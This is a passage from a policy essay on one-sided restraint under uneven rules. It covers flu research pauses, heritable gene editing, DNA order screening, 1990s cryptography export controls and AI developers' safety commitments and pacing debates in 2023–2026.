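In 2011 two teams, one in Rotterdam and one in Wisconsin, created versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. After a public outcry, 39 leading influenza researchers, including the heads of both teams, announced a 60-day pause in January 2012 that ended up lasting a year. Like the pause of 1974, it covered nearly everyone able to do the work, so no participant fell behind a rival by taking part. But it began after the most controversial experiments were complete, and both teams published their results during it, so it delayed only the follow-up work.

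In January 2013 the researchers declared that the paused work could resume in countries whose governments had settled their safety rules. The United States had not settled its rules, so American laboratories had to wait, as did foreign projects with American funding. The partial rule thus applied abroad only to American-funded work, and scientists in the same foreign cities could restart if they had other sponsors.

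The United States government imposed the second pause in October 2014, after a series of accidents with dangerous germs at federal laboratories. It stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked privately funded researchers to stop as well but could not require it. The pause initially halted 21 projects, and the NIH later allowed ten of them to continue. It ended in December 2017, when the government began reviewing such proposals case by case.

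Nobody appears to have measured whether the pause led laboratories outside it to do more of this work. The harm from an escaped virus is shared, so this gap is more serious than it would be for a medical treatment. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for such dangerous experiments. A funding halt does not cover research without federal money, the same limit Fredrickson had run into in 1977, so the order also told officials to produce a strategy for that research, including proposals for any new laws needed.

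### Gene-edited babies

Changes to sperm, eggs or early embryos can pass to later generations, and countries restricted them differently. When Cook-Deegan surveyed the rules in 1997, making such changes was a crime in Germany, and Britain's licensing authority for embryo research could not permit them. The American advisory committee said only that it would not consider proposals "at present". The American position was easy to reverse if the science improved, but it had gaps. One proposed technique would have replaced a small set of faulty genes by moving the nucleus of one woman's egg into another's. The technique involved no recombinant DNA, so a private clinic could have used it without asking the committee.

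In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Chinese regulations had prohibited this since 2003 but set no specific criminal penalty. Like Cline, he was bound by a rule and broke it, and the authorities again failed to detect the violation. He had used a forged ethics approval, and several American scientists who knew of his plans did not report them. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019 for practising medicine illegally, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

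National rules are more likely to work for heritable gene editing than for viruses, because most of the harm falls on the children whose genes are edited. A German ban protects children conceived in Germany whatever happens in China. It cannot stop parents from travelling to a country that allows the procedure, but few would do so while scientists everywhere consider it unsafe.

### Screening DNA orders

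The 1976 guidelines did not cover synthetic DNA. It has since become the focus of regulation, because a buyer might order the genes of a dangerous virus by post. In 2009 several leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to check their customers and the sequences those customers order. The consortium estimates that it represents about 80% of the world's capacity to make synthetic genes.

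How much protection this gives depends on how dangerous buyers choose a supplier. Suppose that members hold 80% of the market and catch 90% of dangerous orders, and that other suppliers catch none:

| | Buyers choose suppliers at random | Half of buyers seek out suppliers that don't screen |
|---|---|---|
| Members catch 90% of dangerous orders | 72% caught | 36% caught |
| Members catch every dangerous order | 80% caught | 40% caught |
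| All suppliers screen, and catch 90% | 90% caught | 90% caught |

It is reasonable to assume that a careless scientist who does not realise an order is dangerous chooses a supplier at random, but a determined criminal will look for one not bound by the screening rules. Better screening by the members therefore does very little to stop the criminal, and covering the remaining suppliers helps far more than their 20% market share suggests. Laboratory accidents are different because an unbound laboratory adds only its own risk to the total, whereas an unbound supplier can attract dangerous customers from all the others.

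The assumption that members catch 90% may also be generous, and wide coverage is of limited use if the covered suppliers check orders badly. In a test made public in 2024, MIT researchers, with the FBI's knowledge, ordered pieces of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them.

For years American screening guidance was voluntary. Like the 1976 guidelines, the November 2026 policy on federal grantees attaches conditions to public funding, but it applies them to purchases, so it can influence companies that receive no grants. Certification might also improve screening by suppliers that already claim to do it.

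But the policy still lets privately funded laboratories buy from anyone. Trump's May 2025 order had called for screening outside federally funded research too, and the new policy does not provide it. A supplier that sells only to private customers can still avoid the cost of screening and charge less, and buyers with something to hide have the strongest reason to look for such a supplier.

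## Cryptography and national export controls

Unlike synthetic DNA, which a supplier has to make and ship, encryption software can be sent abroad over a telephone line, and travellers can carry the mathematics behind it in their heads. The American government nevertheless spent half a century trying to slow the spread of strong encryption, mainly through controls that applied only to exports from the United States.

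### One discovery, made twice

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Before the 1970s, the sender and receiver had to agree on a key in advance, for example by sending a courier. Public-key cryptography lets two people who have never met communicate securely over an open line. The receiver publishes a number that anyone can use to scramble a message, and keeps secret the numbers needed to unscramble it.

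Clifford Cocks, a young recruit to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, found the first practical method. In *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973), the receiver chooses two prime numbers and publishes their product. If the primes are 5 and 7, the published number is 35. To send the message "2", the sender raises 2 to the 35th power, divides by 35 and sends the remainder, which is 18. The receiver uses the primes to work out a second exponent, 11, then raises 18 to the 11th power and divides by 35, which leaves the original 2 as the remainder. An eavesdropper would first have to split 35 into 5 and 7, which is trivial here but extremely slow when the primes are hundreds of digits long.

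Cocks was building on an idea that a colleague, James Ellis, had in 1969 but could not put into practice, according to *Non-secret encryption*. American academics later went through the same steps in public, though in a different order:

| Step | GCHQ, in secret | United States, in public |
|---|---|---|
| The idea of encrypting without a shared secret | Ellis, 1969 | Stanford, 1976 |
| A practical method using the product of two primes | Cocks, 1973 | Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), 1977 |
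| A method for agreeing on a key over an open line | Malcolm Williamson, 1974 | Stanford, 1976 |

GCHQ disclosed its work only in 1997. Its secrecy had kept these ideas from the public for two to seven years, and after that it mostly hid who had developed them first. Britain may not have gained much from its lead either. Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret* says Britain reportedly hesitated to use the method because it was unsure the method was foolproof.

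The U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* notes that the Stanford researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman did not know about the British work. The secret did not leak, but GCHQ's secrecy could restrain only people who already knew it, and outsiders could make the same discovery without their help. This is only one case, and secret discoveries that nobody else makes seldom come to light.

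### From controlling research to controlling exports

The American publications ended military and intelligence agencies' near-monopoly on cryptography. In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, Diffie and Landau (2005) write that the government then sought the kind of legal power over cryptography that it claimed over nuclear weapons information, which it treated as secret from the moment anyone thought of it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on research and publication, but the committee proposed only that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA for its opinion.

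Unlike physicists under Gregory Breit's wartime system, cryptographers could skip the review or ignore the NSA's opinion. Diffie and Landau call the attempt to get legal control "a dramatic failure".

The government had more success with products. Until the 1990s it classed nearly all encryption for keeping messages secret as a munition, so an exporter needed a State Department licence that named the customer. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study requested by Congress, the rules applied to anyone exporting encryption from the United States, but Americans could make, sell and use encryption of any strength at home. The rules did not cover foreign developers, although many industrial countries had export controls of their own. Banks in any country and the foreign branches of American companies could usually get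 strong American products.

In 1992 the software industry and the government agreed that companies could export mass-market software without individual licences if it used one of two approved encryption methods with keys no longer than 40 bits. The software could use public-key cryptography, with numbers of up to 512 bits, to agree on one of these keys before encrypting a message.

### Why 40 bits was weak

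A bit is a 0 or a 1, so a 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. If the encryption method has no other weakness, an attacker has to try keys one by one and will find the right one, on average, after trying half of them. Each added bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key takes 2¹⁶, or about 65,000, times as long to find as a 40-bit one.

Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, estimated how long this would take with the technology of late 1995. The last row of the table extends their figures to 128 bits:

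| Key length | Average time with $10,000 of off-the-shelf chips | Average time with $10 million of custom chips |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 12 minutes | 0.005 seconds |
| 56 bits | 1.5 years | 6 minutes |
| 128 bits | 7 × 10²¹ years | 5 × 10¹⁶ years |

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group that opposed the controls, supported this work, but practical tests confirm its findings. In the summer of 1995 a researcher in France broke a 40-bit message in eight days using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. A student at MIT then did the same in eight days with one $83,000 machine. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke a 56-bit message in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000, according to Microsoft's *Symmetric Key Length*. The machine found the key after trying only a quarter of the possibilities; on average it would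 have taken about four and a half days. That is between the 19 days that Blaze and colleagues had estimated for $300,000 of off-the-shelf chips and the three hours they had estimated for custom ones. The same machine could have tried every 40-bit key in 12 seconds.

Longer keys would have cost companies very little, since encrypting with 128 bits takes hardly more computing than with 40. Blaze and colleagues recommended at least 75 bits, or 90 for information that had to stay secret for 20 years.

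The National Research Council found no technical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise. The limit was not an obvious victory for the NSA. Diffie and Landau explain that interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select messages worth recording. Weak encryption on even a few percent of the world's messages would have made that sorting much harder.

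### How an export rule affected Americans

Many companies also sold the weak export version of their software in the United States. Customers in the United States and Canada could buy a boxed copy of Netscape's web browser with 128-bit encryption, but the copy that anyone could download had only 40-bit encryption. Downloading was easier, so most American users had the weak version. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. American customers could replace it with a stronger one, but the National Research Council expected that many would not do so.

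American software companies made about half their sales abroad, so few could afford to ignore the export rules. A second version for export was fairly cheap to write but expensive to market and support. If a company sold stronger encryption at home, foreign customers would also know they were getting an inferior product. Some companies left encryption out altogether. Diffie and Landau argue that officials came to value the controls at least as much for their effect at home, where Congress had never restricted encryption, as for their effect abroad.

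The same economy might lead a DNA supplier to screen all its customers, but in this case the practice that spread was weak security.

### Foreign firms and free software

The German company Brokat profited from American export controls that did not bind it. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, cite a government advisory committee's account of its rise. German banks wanted stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers, and Brokat supplied it. Within about four years of its founding, it had 250 employees and half the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in at most 10% of its revenue, so the controls had helped it win a much larger business. Baltimore Technologies, based in Britain and Ireland, sold a program that protected traffic from 40-bit browsers with its own 128-bit encryption.

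American companies also had legal ways around the controls. A company could sell a product without encryption to a friendly foreign firm, which would add the encryption and resell it. RSA Data Security, the American company behind the two approved 40-bit methods, announced that it would help fund work by Chinese government scientists to develop new encryption software.

Free software was even harder to contain. Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year and dropped the case without explanation. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed the program's full source code as a book, in a typeface that a computer could easily scan. The government did not challenge the book, presumably because the First Amendment to the US Constitution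 protects publishing.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the courts to apply the same protection to code in electronic form. He wanted to publish a new encryption method online without a licence. A district court agreed with him, and so did an appeals court in 1999. The appeals court withdrew its opinion so a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules first and persuaded the court it had nothing left to decide. The case therefore left no binding precedent, although the risk of losing it gave the government another reason to relax the rules.

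### What the product surveys counted

Hoffman and colleagues tried to measure how much encryption was available from developers not bound by US export controls. By May 1999 they had found 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more products than in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used methods stronger than the 56-bit American standard. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work.

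*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) repeated the exercise long after the controls had loosened and found 865 products in 55 countries, including 546 from outside the United States. Both surveys relied on web searches and tips from readers, so their counts are minimums, and very few products appeared in both. The fall from 805 foreign products in the earlier survey to 546 therefore does not mean that foreign encryption had declined.

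Schneier and colleagues write that the 1999 survey showed export restrictions had done nothing to reduce the worldwide availability of encryption. The survey's product counts can't support such a strong claim, because they don't show how many products there would have been without the controls. They also don't show how many people used each product, so a program with a dozen users counts as much as a web browser with millions.

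Some of the products were also weaker than advertised. The National Research Council looked at brochures and manuals from an earlier version of the survey. One British product used the 56-bit standard but let users type in their own keys, with a recommended minimum of six letters or digits and no distinction between upper and lower case. Six characters allow 2.2 billion combinations, about one five-hundredth the number of 40-bit keys, so an attacker could have broken a six-character key faster than the encryption in the export version of an American browser. But the Council did not think American security products were better on average, and Hoffman and colleagues also judged the two groups comparable.

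### Estimates of lost sales

Trade groups produced very different figures for what the controls cost American companies:

| Who made the estimate | What it covered | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| National Computer Security Association, cited by the Software Publishers Association | Known losses in 1993 | $160 million |
| Business Software Alliance, 1993 | Revenue "at risk" | $6–9 billion |
| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | Potential exposure in 2000, encryption products | $3–6 billion |
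| The same | Potential exposure in 2000, associated computer systems | $30–60 billion |

All of these groups represented companies or professionals with an interest in the answer. Only the first figure describes losses that had supposedly happened, while the others describe sales that companies might lose. National security officials thought the industry's claims were considerably overstated.

The National Research Council could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. Lost sales are hard to identify because a customer who rejects an American product may dislike its price as well as its encryption. How much of each sale to count is also unclear, since few people buy a word processor for its encryption, but if they reject it for lacking encryption, the company loses the price of the whole program. The Council put the low end at several hundred million dollars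 a year, which it considered too small to settle the policy debate but not trivial.

### What the controls achieved

Officials expected foreigners to obtain strong encryption eventually. Senior intelligence officials told the National Research Council that their ability to intercept communications would inevitably decline, and they wanted export controls to delay that decline. The licensing process also let them see what companies were developing.

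By this standard, the controls partly worked. The Council concluded that they had slowed the use of encryption worldwide. American companies dominated mass-market software, and a 1996 government study found no general-purpose foreign programs with built-in encryption. Foreign security products were separate programs that users had to find, install and learn, which few people did. Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, accept that the policy succeeded for 40 of its 50 years.

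The size of the delay is unknown. Few people used encryption in the United States either, which could mean that lack of interest mattered more than the rules. But the export controls had weakened American products too, so American users are a poor comparison group. The Council thought lack of interest and the controls had probably both contributed.

The delay was also uneven. Major powers made their own encryption, which was unbreakable in practice and beyond the reach of American export rules. The controls worked best on ordinary companies and individuals, who used whatever encryption came with their software. This was useful for intelligence gathering, which depends on collecting large amounts of unprotected traffic, but much less useful against a government or criminal group determined to hide.

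### The retreat of 1996 to 2000

The government first tried to trade looser limits for guaranteed access to encrypted messages. In 1993 it proposed Clipper, an 80-bit encryption standard under which federal agencies would hold copies of the keys, but few people adopted it. In 1996 it offered to let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop ways for the authorities to recover keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation broke a message encrypted with a 56-bit key. The government dropped the key-recovery condition that September, but by then customers expected 128-bit keys.

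American officials also tried to get foreign competitors bound by similar export limits. In December 1998 they persuaded the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinate export controls, to exempt mass-market encryption only for keys of up to 64 bits. But each country applied the agreement in its own way, and some had never restricted encryption exports. Reports then emerged about Echelon, an American-led network that intercepted commercial satellite traffic. They gave European governments that had disagreed about encryption a common reason to want protection from American intelligence.

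In the United States, a bill to free most encryption exports had passed five committees of the House of Representatives by 1999. Vice President Al Gore, who was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support, announced new rules that September. When they took effect on 14 January 2000, key length stopped being a major factor in export decisions. Companies could export most retail products after a single government review, but sales of other strong products to foreign governments still needed closer scrutiny. In June 2000 the European Union abolished its controls on trade with close partners, and the United States matched the change within weeks to keep its companies competitive.

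Diffie and Landau give two further reasons for the retreat. Volunteers around the world were writing software together and publishing the code, so there was often no single company to hold responsible. The American military also wanted to save money by buying commercial software, and it needed that software to be secure.

### Weak modes that outlived the rule

Web servers kept supporting the old export modes so that they could communicate with old browsers. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, a 2015 paper by Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, describes how an attack called Logjam uses this against modern browsers. When a browser connects to a secure site, the two first agree on which encryption to use. An attacker who controls the connection can alter this exchange so that they use a 512-bit export mode, although both support something stronger. The attacker can then break the encryption and read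 or change the data. A 512-bit number is too short because attackers have mathematical shortcuts against public-key methods, which therefore need much longer numbers than ordinary keys do.

SecurityWeek reported that 8.4% of the million most popular web domains were vulnerable to Logjam, along with many mail servers. That figure counts vulnerable sites, whether or not anyone had attacked them. An earlier attack called FREAK had exploited export modes in a similar way. Logjam also relied on a flaw in the protocol, and site owners could have switched off the old modes years before. But companies had built those modes to satisfy the export rules, and the modes were still endangering users 15 years after the government relaxed those rules.

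### Access to encrypted services today

Governments now tend to seek access to specific services instead of limiting key lengths. A 2016 British law lets ministers issue a technical capability notice, a secret order that requires a company to maintain the ability to help investigators. Britain served one on Apple over its online storage service. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its optional Advanced Data Protection feature from British users (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). The feature stores the encryption keys on users' own devices, so Apple cannot read their files even if a court orders it to.

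The law could affect Apple, an American company, because it has customers in Britain. The law's effect outside Britain is less clear. In August 2025 the American director of national intelligence said that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data, but the *Financial Times* reported a new order the next month. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the judges hearing Apple's challenge, confirmed on 19 November 2026 that a notice exists. They have not yet considered whether it is lawful, and the parties expect a hearing in the first half of 2027. Users outside Britain could still turn the feature on as of 21 November, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

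Developers with no business in Britain have much less to lose by ignoring such an order, and some projects have no company behind them. The anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a free program for encrypting disks, abandoned it in 2014. By 2016 other programmers were maintaining versions of it in France, Germany and Tanzania. Companies can also move. The encrypted-phone company Silent Circle moved its headquarters from the United States to Switzerland in 2014.

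Schneier and colleagues conclude that national access laws mainly expose innocent people, because serious criminals can easily switch to a foreign product. GCHQ officials argued in 2018 that criminals would not simply switch once they knew the authorities had access to a service. The history of export controls partly supports both sides, since strong alternatives were available throughout the 1990s but most people never installed them. However, most of those people had no particular reason to fear interception, while someone planning a serious crime does and needs to persuade only a few accomplices to install the same program.

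## AI developers under uneven rules, 2023 to 2026

Britain could serve a secret order on Apple because Apple has British customers. The European Union's AI Act applies to foreign developers on the same principle, but other governments have set the scope of their AI rules differently. By December 2026, all the leading AI developers had to follow some safety rules, but no single rule covered all of them.

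### Who is bound to what

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Companies that put such a model on the European market | Models kept off that market |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Smaller developers |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Large developers whose models are available in New York | Smaller developers |
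| China's measures on generative AI, since August 2023 | Services offered to the public in mainland China | Research, internal use and services for foreign users |
| American executive order of June 2026 | Companies that volunteer for government review | Everyone else |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Six companies, voluntarily | Everyone else |

The European rules come with a voluntary code of practice on transparency, copyright and safety, which companies can follow to show they comply with the Act. Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral. Meta refused, saying the code restricts innovation. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, according to the European Commission. The large Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed, according to *General-Purpose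 AI Code of Practice*.

A company that refuses to sign the European code must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does. It may also get closer attention from regulators. Bertuzzi wrote in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The American government once offered faster patents to genetic engineering companies that followed its guidelines, but no law bound those companies. The European code only offers an easier way to comply to companies that the Act already binds.

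New York's law is similar to California's but gives companies 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report a serious safety incident. The federal government has relied on voluntary cooperation from companies. An early draft of the June order would have given it 90 days to examine the most advanced models before release. PPC Land reports that the final version cut this to 30 days after industry objections. In September six companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

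China's 2023 measures deal mainly with harm within China, including harm the government attributes to political content. A Chinese company must satisfy regulators before it offers a chatbot to the Chinese public, but the measures don't apply to a model it develops and uses only in its own laboratory.

Most of these rules require companies to assess risks, write safety plans and report incidents. None of them limits how fast a company may improve its models.

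### Safeguards that depend on rivals

The leading companies have also published safety frameworks, which describe the capabilities they would consider dangerous and the safeguards those capabilities would require. Several frameworks have allowed weaker safeguards if competitors don't have equivalent ones. When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it announced that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. Google DeepMind similarly wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted them.

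Whether such a clause is reasonable depends on the danger. If a rival has released a model that will help anybody make a biological weapon, a criminal can use that model, so another company's refusal to help prevents very little. DNA suppliers that screen their orders have the same problem, because buyers can go to a supplier that doesn't. But a company that trains a model it can't control creates an additional danger, however careless its rivals have been, so a clause that covers both cases is too broad.

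If every company has such a clause, one careless release could also give all of them a reason to relax their safeguards. OpenAI tried to limit this by promising that it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and still keep its own safeguards more protective.

Anthropic's commitments have changed the most. In 2023 it promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures had not kept up. A version from October 2024 added that if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". In February 2026 the company dropped its promise to hold back regardless of what rivals did, and promised instead to delay development if it was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. A leader can wait more easily than a follower can, as in Roussel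 and colleagues' model, but a promise that binds only the leader stops applying when a rival catches up.

### How far apart the developers are

How much a developer bound by rules can slow down without losing its lead depends on how far behind the others are. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. Epoch compared when each country's models reached the same level on a set of standard tests. Using a similar method in October 2025, it estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about three months behind the best models of any kind.

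Amodei's more recent figures are similar. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym, he wrote in November 2026 that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. All of these estimates cover models that outsiders can examine. The true lead could be longer if American companies wait longer than Chinese companies to release their best models.

Some Chinese AI progress depends on American models. A developer can train its own model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation, or it can steal the better model. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, an effect called negative leakage, because there would be less to distil or steal.

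The argument weakens if American companies succeed in protecting their models. Chinese developers would then fall further behind, but they would also depend less on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow them less.

### What the rules cost

Few public figures exist on the cost of complying with these AI laws. The direct cost is probably small for a leading developer, since it already tests its models and writes safety plans. A violation of California's law can cost up to $1 million, while the EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion could ignore California's law and treat the penalty as a business expense, but its EU fine could reach $1.5 billion.

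Comparing companies that signed the European code with those that refused wouldn't show how much the Act costs, because the Act binds both groups. Experience with Europe's data protection law suggests that smaller companies would feel the burden most.

Slowing development would cost companies far more than filing paperwork. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a cap on the share of a company's computing power that it can spend on making its models more capable. In the paper's illustration, a company cuts that share from 64% to 19% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. The company might earn more at first if there was demand for the extra service. The loss would come later, when a competitor not bound by the cap had a better model to sell.

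### A six-week delay

The closest thing to a test of one-sided restraint among AI developers began in late 2026. In July, employees of the leading companies had published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which said that "each company—and country—is under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. By a later count, it had 1,386 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research.

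In September Amodei proposed three steps towards this. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek coordination with authoritarian ones. Anthropic took only the first step on its own. The other two require agreement from others, and hosting evaluators needn't slow a company down much.

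Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to improve later models.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In his view the driver needs to stop, and Anthropic was offering to slow from 90 km/h to 85. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was real, since the company might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. Larsen and Dean's proposal would give outsiders a better way to tell whether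 a pause was real, because companies would publish how they divide their computing power and an independent auditor would check the figures.

Investors did not seem worried. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, to $98.85. The shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before, so other factors were clearly affecting the price too. Still, they should have fallen if investors expected the company to lose its position because of the delay.

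It is too soon to know how rivals will respond, and their response matters more than the six weeks. Under some conditions in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader's slowdown is worthwhile only if the follower also slows down after catching up.

### How forecasters estimate a delay

Lifland's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days comes from a computer model of AI progress. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes an earlier version, which starts with the trend METR measured in the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The forecasters extend this trend and guess how long the tasks must be before AI could do all of a company's coding.

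The model then adds feedback. A company's "effective compute" is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of its software, S. The software improves at the rate

dS/dt = S^(1 − β) × R

where R is research effort and β measures how much harder new improvements become to find as the software gets better. Research effort depends on how many experiments a company can run and on its "research taste", or skill at choosing and interpreting them. More capable AI increases both, so it speeds up the work that leads to the next model.

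Nobody knows the right values for all these quantities, so the forecasters run many simulations with different values and take the median result. They can estimate the effect of a delay by running the model with and without it and comparing the dates at which AI reaches a given ability.

By a rough calculation, a six-week delay in using a new model can set Anthropic's research back by only a few days. Its researchers keep working with the models they already have, so the company loses only the extra speed the new model would have given them. Over 42 days, it loses about 2.5 days of progress if the new model would have made research 6% faster, and three weeks if it would have made research 50% faster. The loss therefore depends heavily on how much each new model speeds up research, which is one of the hardest quantities to measure.

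A waiting period that applies to every new model has a larger effect, since the lost time adds up from one model to the next. The AI Futures Project's estimates for several measures are:

| Measure | Delay to AI that can do all AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

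Amodei had suggested making the longer wait a legal requirement. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that, under the 15% cap on computing power, the "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid improvement driven by AI systems doing AI research, would come a year later.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, got similar results for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. They estimate that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They say the delays are this short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Their results are a useful check on the calculations but not independent evidence, because they based their estimates on the AI Futures Project's model.

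The AI Futures Model's developers warn that only some of its values rest on data and call the rest "intuitive guesses". Their 2025 revision moved the median forecast for fully automated coding by three to five years, mostly because of changes to the model rather than new evidence. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 adjustable values in the AI Futures Model and offers an alternative with eight. An estimate of a delay is probably more reliable than a forecast of a date, because a delay is the difference between two runs of the model and an error that shifts both by the same amount cancels out, though an error about how much AI speeds up research would not.

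Even a correct estimate for one company would be a poor guide to the world as a whole if its rivals kept going. A company that adopted the 60- to 90-day wait alone would reach automated AI research about two months later, which could use up most of its lead over other American companies. If the whole American industry adopted it, the delay of 3.5 to 5 months would be shorter than the industry's lead of 6 to 12 months over China. A year's delay would use up the entire lead unless Chinese developers slowed down too.

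### Whether to act before China does

Amodei wants to slow down but not stop. In November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But in September he had written that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. He estimates that the American lead over China is at most that long, so a slowdown by the United States alone could provide that much time only if its lead grew or China also slowed down. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei's answer is that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

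Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any lead, and so would probably need an international agreement. He recommends that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China proved determined to race, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

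Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, explains why a careful company might refuse to stop alone. Suppose it thinks the chance of a good outcome is 80% if it builds the technology first and 60% if a rival does. Stopping alone would lower the chance to 60% unless it led to an agreement. If an agreement would raise the chance to 95%, stopping is worthwhile when it leads to one more than 57% of the time. The required probability is lower under Lifland's plan, since companies could resume if the talks failed. Much of the disagreement between Amodei and Lifland is therefore about how China would respond, which nobody has tested.

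American officials have mostly treated the lead as something to protect. Fortune (2026) reported that President Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier draft of the June order because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead".

In *AI Regulation and the China Question* (Sunstein, 2026), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that American regulation can be worthwhile even before China acts. His first example is the Clean Air Act, which is worth having whether or not China passes a similar law because it protects Americans from air pollution produced in America. Greenhouse gases are a harder case because the harm is global, but American cuts still reduce the damage to Americans whatever other countries do, and they may encourage other countries to follow.

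He adds that AI companies are already subject to laws on fraud, libel and trespass, and that it would be strange to lift these until China had equivalents. He supports a new regulator that would build on such laws to prevent serious domestic harm, as long as it didn't stifle desirable innovation or endanger American interests.

In a comment below the essay, Matt Reardon objects that AI differs from emissions because, past some level of ability, the winner of the race may take everything, and there is a small chance that the same conduct ends in disaster for everyone. He accepts that some regulation is worthwhile regardless of competition, but argues that the current debate is about rules strong enough to protect against existential risk, which directly affect who wins.

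Sunstein is clearly right about local harm. For shared harm, the answer depends on whether each developer adds its own risk, as polluters do, or the risk depends only on how careful the winner is. Sunstein's condition that regulation must not endanger American interests doesn't resolve the second case. Both cases can be partly true. As long as American developers have the most capable models, they are probably the most likely source of a new kind of accident, so American rules would cover much of the immediate danger even if they couldn't determine who eventually wins.

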